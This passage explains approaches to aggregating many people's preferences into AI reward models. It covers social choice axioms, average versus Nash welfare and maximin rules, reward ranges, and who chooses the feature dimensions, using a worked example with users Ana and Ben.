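More flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with a limit on its parameters. They liken the limited size of the weights to a budget. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have more influence on how that budget is used. In the example above, it goes to separating response 1 from response 2.

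Hollender and Kraiczy therefore look for conditions on the data. For linear rewards and under suitable assumptions, they recover the unanimity condition if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and are equally large. The majority condition can still fail. Real texts won't meet these requirements exactly, but a developer can choose pairs that come closer. They also note that many raters rarely agree unanimously. The unanimity condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

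Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data unchanged and allow each response a small correction to its linear reward. They find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. A correction is useless for a response that nobody has compared, so a second version of their method also penalises mistakes that the linear reward makes without the correction. On a dataset of real preferences, the linear reward from this second version broke the two conditions 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit did.

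### Average, compromise, range or no shared reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should maximise the average reward. A person's choices don't change if we add a constant to all their rewards, so a shared ranking shouldn't change either. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this condition. They reject unequal weights because counting some people more than others is hard to justify.

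The example of Ana and Ben shows why other rules fail. Maximin picks the response that is best for whoever is worse off. Ana's rewards for A and B are 4.2 and 3.65, and Ben's are 2.7 and 3.6. The lower reward is 2.7 for A and 3.6 for B, so maximin picks B. Adding 4 to both of Ben's rewards changes none of his choices, but the lower rewards become 4.2 for A and 3.65 for B, so maximin picks A. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together, also switches from B to A.

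The argument is weaker if people's rewards have a meaningful zero. Suppose we measure gains over a default response scoring (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), which is worth 3.3 to Ana and 2.2 to Ben. A then gains Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.5, for a product of 0.45. B gains them 0.35 and 1.4, for a product of 0.49, so B wins. Adding a constant to someone's rewards no longer changes the winner, and neither does tripling Ana's weights, because that triples both products. Nash welfare over gains therefore doesn't require comparing Ana's points with Ben's, as an average does. But the winner depends on the default. With a more accurate but less warm default, at (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), the products are 0.24 for A and 0.065 for B, so A wins.

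People who favour a compromise care about how benefits are distributed as well as about the total. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but with two people, multiplying their benefits gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so a rule that maximises the product chooses the first. Such a rule might suit a public information service, where serving some people badly is worse than giving everyone an answer that is only decent.

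Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the worst case is sensible here because there is a special reason to let harmfulness rule out an answer. It's less clear that a personal preference, such as a dislike of jokes, should also be able to rule one out.

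A shared-feature model can supply such a range without extra training. If users' weights have mean w̄ and covariance Σ, and d holds the score differences between two responses, then the reward difference has mean w̄·d and variance dᵀΣd across users. For A minus B, the mean is −0.175 and the standard deviation is 0.725. B's average lead is small compared with this spread, which indicates that users disagree about which response is better. A developer could then ask the user or offer both responses.

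The remaining position is that training shouldn't produce a shared ranking of A and B. Barreto and colleagues argue that fitting one reward amounts to inventing a single user with average preferences. When people read separate replies, Ana can have A and Ben can have B, and neither loses anything. Ranking replies separately for each person is the best answer for matters of taste, provided the system can learn their weights. It doesn't work for new users, for texts with many readers or for replies that can harm someone else. Shirali and colleagues also think a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

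### Who chooses the dimensions?

All these rules take the scores from φ as given, so the choice of dimensions can decide a dispute before anyone discusses weights. If φ scored only accuracy and warmth, A would beat B for anyone with positive weights. Ben would still object to long answers, but his objection would not be counted.

The form of a dimension matters too. Nasipuri and colleagues note that a linear reward allows only two of the six possible rankings of three responses on a line. So a reward that is linear in length can't rank a medium-length summary first for people who want one, like Ines, even if they all vote for it.

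Choosing the schema is therefore partly a question of fairness. A developer who asks users to vote on the weights for a fixed list of features decides which complaints they can express. With a learned basis, that depends on the training data, and there may be no dimension for what a group cares about if the group is small or its members answer few questions.

A fairer procedure would let people propose dimensions before anyone sets weights, and would publish the list with the rule for scoring each one. The developer could then check which groups answer consistently but still get poor predictions, and ask them what is missing. It makes sense to accept proposals generously, because a dimension that most people don't care about can have a population weight near zero, while leaving it out sets its weight to zero for everyone, including the people who proposed it.
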